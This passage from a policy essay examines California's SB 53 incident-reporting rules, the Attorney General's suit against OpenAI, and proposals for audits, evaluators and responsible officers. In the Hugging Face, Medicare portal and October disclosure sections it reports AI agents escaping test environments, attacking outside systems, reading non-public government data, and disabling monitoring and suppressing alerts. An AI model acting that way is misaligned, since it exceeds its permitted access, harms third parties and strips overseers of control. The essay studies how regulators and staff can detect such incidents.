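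Clear rules on method would also help. A company could require staff to use a messaging system that keeps records, and give the evaluator its own copy so that neither side could delete anything unnoticed. It could promise only a warning for a first mistake that revealed no secret, which would turn OpenAI's statement about forgiving good-faith errors into a promise employees could rely on. It could also give a written reason to anyone it dismisses over contact with an evaluator, and let a board committee review the decision before it takes effect. The committee could examine secret evidence that the company would never make public.

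These would still be company rules, which the company could change or apply unevenly. A legislature could go further by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Bullock's doubts are understandable if that included any group calling itself a safety organisation, because the state has no control over how such a group keeps secrets. A narrower law could cover only evaluators that the company has engaged, that have promised confidentiality, and that receive information relevant to their assignment. Under that law, what Korbak told METR about the Hugging Face attack would probably be protected if it revealed a violation or a serious danger. Balesni's exchange with Greenblatt about future model designs probably would not be, since it was not part of METR's investigation.

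## Who in the company decides what regulators are told

Even if the law protected what employees tell evaluators, the state would still learn about most incidents from the company. SB 53 requires developers to publish some safety information and send other information to the state. Each time, someone at the company has to decide whether the duty applies and how much to disclose, and SB 53 lets the company choose that person. The decision will usually involve the staff who investigated the incident, the lawyers who compared it with the legal definition and an executive who approves the result.

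### What developers must disclose

California law requires a large frontier developer's published safety framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, security for unreleased model weights and the response to critical safety incidents. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

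Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much third-party evaluators were involved. The company decides whether a modification is substantial, using criteria from its own framework. It doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, even if it uses that model for important work for months.

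The state is supposed to learn about internal models through a confidential channel at the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do not have to send the assessment itself.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The OES reporting form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 allows, but does not require, a company to amend its report if it learns more after filing.

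| Duty | What the company has to judge | Evidence that could show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Which thresholds, tests and safeguards to promise | Records of what staff actually did |
| Publish a transparency report | Whether a change to a model is substantial, and how to summarise the results | The full assessments |
| Send OES summaries on internal use | How to assess the risk, and what to leave out | The full assessments and staff who worked on them |
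| Report an incident within 15 days | Whether it meets the definition, and when the company discovered it | System logs, dated messages and the victim's account |
| Give a warning within 24 hours | Whether the danger is imminent, and which authority to tell | The same records |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Whether the statement is accurate, or at least reasonable and made in good faith | What executives had read when they approved it |
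| Redact published documents only where necessary | Whether a passage would endanger trade secrets, security or public safety, or break another law | The unredacted copy |

A company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years, so investigators have something to check. No similar rule covers incidents. A company that decides an event is not reportable does not have to record the decision or the reasons for it. SB 53 also gives OES no power to inspect a developer's files.

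### The attack that fell below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of these rules. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

LawAI was slightly more cautious. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply because they require death, bodily injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. LawAI thought the attack might meet some of the conditions for this kind but doubted that it met them all.

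OpenAI could say that the whole attack arose from an evaluation. A critic could answer that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and that deceiving OpenAI was a separate matter. They could also disagree about whether an attack that injured nobody showed a greater risk of killing more than 50 people. Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI published its investigation, so OES may not have had all the facts. But the agency that receives the reports agreed that the company did not have to file one, so executives were not overriding an obvious legal duty.

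The date of discovery would have been just as hard to settle. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation. If these events had been reportable and a court had treated them as a single incident, the deadline for the report would have been 12 July if counted from 27 June, or 5 August if counted from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the attack.

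SB 53 does not define "discovering". California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of what its agents learn and ought in good faith to pass on, so the 15-day reporting period could start when an engineer understands what has happened, even if no executive hears about it for another two weeks.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law it once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That threshold is much lower than 50 deaths and would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring requirement might not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, although OpenAI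 also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and none of them triggered California's disclosure rules either. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. This requirement doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill in 2024.

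### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on his claims. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

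The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. For example, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state says OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

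OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. They could include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as one that took over a server. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious most of the cases were.

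The state says OpenAI refused to supply those details. Headwaters Wire reports that the office of California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and that, according to the complaint, the company "failed to substantially comply". Bonta describes the response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting an organisation that had not yet fixed a vulnerability. But SB 53's permission to redact applies to documents a company publishes, not to its answers to a subpoena.

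OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI announced the attack itself and published far more about it than California law required. But a company can be open about one incident and still choose what to reveal about others, so this doesn't answer the allegation about the other incidents.

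Bonta also cites an October disclosure that may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The company would then have to judge whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed one.

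### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and neither of the state's two claims is brought under SB 53 itself.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that the tests nearly caused a catastrophe. If OpenAI told customers that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it did not, that could count as fraudulent. OpenAI can reply that its statements were accurate when it made them, or too general to mislead anyone.

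A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes, although it reduced how much clean-up they had to fund. Lead paint stays on walls for decades, but the attack on Hugging Face is over, so OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state would probably respond by pointing to the 80 other cases.

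These older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53's rules for developers provide for penalties of up to $1 million but don't mention court orders to change how a company tests its models. In this suit Bonta can ask for such an order, and for OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties he seeks are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, though a court might count differently.

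SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws as "unlawful" practices, and SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. If the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework that OpenAI must follow under SB 53, failing to monitor as promised could also violate SB 53. The state would then have to show that the promise concerned catastrophic risk. It can avoid that burden by arguing instead that OpenAI misled the public about safety in general.

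### The Australian Medicare portal

According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that in another incident, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly found out about the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay of 10 to 40 days depending on the date in August.

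SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Reading private data does not physically injure anyone or come close to causing $1 billion in property damage. The incident would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 would not have required the company or the office to tell Australia.

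Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds personal information to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. The duty would therefore fall on the agency responsible for the portal, not on the company whose agents got in. The agency normally has 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but it cannot begin until it suspects one.

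OpenAI was reviewing a large amount of past activity by its agents in August, and it would have wanted to confirm what had happened before alarming a foreign government. That could justify waiting a few days, but it is a weaker reason for waiting weeks, because the company could have sent a short warning and corrected it later. The agency could then have preserved its own logs and checked whether the weakness was still open. Without a legal deadline, OpenAI's managers decided when they were sure enough to notify the agency.

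### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged messages describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but managers decided against it. OpenAI said the messages had not met its standard for a referral to police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

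SB 53 was not yet in force in June 2025, and it would not have applied anyway, because it concerns catastrophes in which the model plays one of three listed roles. Canadian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. OpenAI was therefore applying its own standard. It later told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police under a revised standard.

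The decision is easier to criticise now that the shooting has happened. Many people write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts without planning to hurt anyone, and a company that reported all of them would expose harmless users to police visits and discourage people from seeking help. The employees who wanted to call the police may also have argued for reporting accounts that never led to violence, but the public has no figures on those and knows about this one because of the shooting.

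Legislators can remove some of this discretion where they can define what must be reported. American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. A threat in a private conversation with a chatbot is much harder to define. A law could at least require companies to publish their referral standard and record their reasons in close cases, so that a regulator could check how they applied the standard.

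### What employees can add

An incident report gives the company's conclusion, while employees may have the evidence behind it. An engineer's dated message could show that her team understood an incident two weeks before the discovery date the company reported. Someone who worked on a risk assessment could say that a manager removed the worst result from the summary for OES. A member of the security team could list incidents that the company examined and decided not to report.

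Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit may make that easier for OpenAI's staff because it relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which is a state statute. An engineer with reasonable cause to believe that her company misled the public about its testing could report this to the Attorney General with the protection of section 1102.5. She would not have to show that the case met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

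The California Attorney General already quotes a public warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a catastrophic loss of control. The quotation supports the state's claim that the danger is urgent, but it doesn't help prove what OpenAI knew in July. A dated log or a message to a manager would be far more useful for that.

Employees' accounts can also be incomplete or mistaken. An engineer may know that her team found an incident but not that another department reported it, and she may mistake a lawyer's careful reading of the definition of an incident for a cover-up. Investigators need the company's records to check her account. Her report still gives them something specific to request, which helps when a company has responded to a broad subpoena by providing blog posts.

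Starting in 2027, OES must produce an annual anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from covered employees. The public will then be able to roughly compare what companies and employees report. If employees report many incidents and companies almost none, legislators will have a reason to investigate. The comparison won't show who was right about any single event, and low numbers in both reports could mean either that little went wrong or that nobody spoke up.

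In the Tumbler Ridge case, these protections would have done little for an employee who called the police herself. She would have revealed a user's private conversation against her managers' decision, and she would have struggled to claim protection under section 1102.5, because violent messages do not necessarily disclose a violation of California or federal law. Neither the company nor its employees had a legal duty to speak, so the decision stayed with her managers.

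### Audits, embedded evaluators and responsible officers

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the requirement came from recommendations by the governor's expert group, and that the bill gave the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were. Illinois included an audit requirement in its SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors.

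An auditor who checks only the incidents a company has reported will miss the most important mistakes, so she also needs to see a sample of the events it decided not to report. The company must therefore keep a record of those events. An annual audit would not catch an attack like the one on Hugging Face in time to stop it, but it could show months beforehand that nobody was monitoring the test environment. An audit against the company's own framework can show whether the company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were strong enough.

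Embedded evaluators can learn about events sooner. A researcher in the company's offices may hear about an escape the day it happens and ask why nobody has reported it. But the terms of her access may limit what she can do next, just as OpenAI restricts what Apollo may publish. Evaluators may also become reluctant to challenge colleagues they have worked with for months, and they will want the company to invite them back.

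Financial law offers one way to address that reluctance. If the auditor of a listed American company finds a serious illegal act and management does not deal with it properly, the auditor must report this to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, even if it resigns. AI auditors and embedded evaluators could have a similar duty to tell OES about an unreported incident. The company could not then end the matter by refusing to confirm their findings.

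It would help to know who in the company decides what regulators are told. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and an officer who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison. Britain's financial regulators can penalise a senior manager if her firm breaks a rule in the area she runs and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but it does not require an officer to sign an incident report or a decision not to file one.

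Making a named officer responsible would change how information moves inside the company. Executives who have to sign financial reports often ask the people below them to certify their own parts first, rather than rely on verbal assurances. An AI company's responsible officer would have a similar reason to ask the evaluation team in writing whether anything had escaped. An engineer who knew about an incident would then have to disclose it or lie on the record, and if she disclosed it, she could later show that she had.

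An officer afraid of personal liability might overwhelm OES with reports of every minor malfunction, or tell colleagues to discuss incidents only by phone. The company might also give the title to someone too junior to overrule the head of research. The law could reduce these problems by requiring the officer to be a senior executive, and by penalising bad faith or a failure to ask obvious questions rather than honest mistakes about a difficult definition.

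These checks would also work better together. The officer would record each decision and its date, an auditor would review a sample, and an embedded evaluator or an employee could point out events missing from the record. For the Medicare portal, such a record would have shown who at OpenAI learned of the access in August and why that person waited until 10 September. Only legislators could make such a delay unlawful, by requiring a company to warn the organisations its agents break into by a set deadline.
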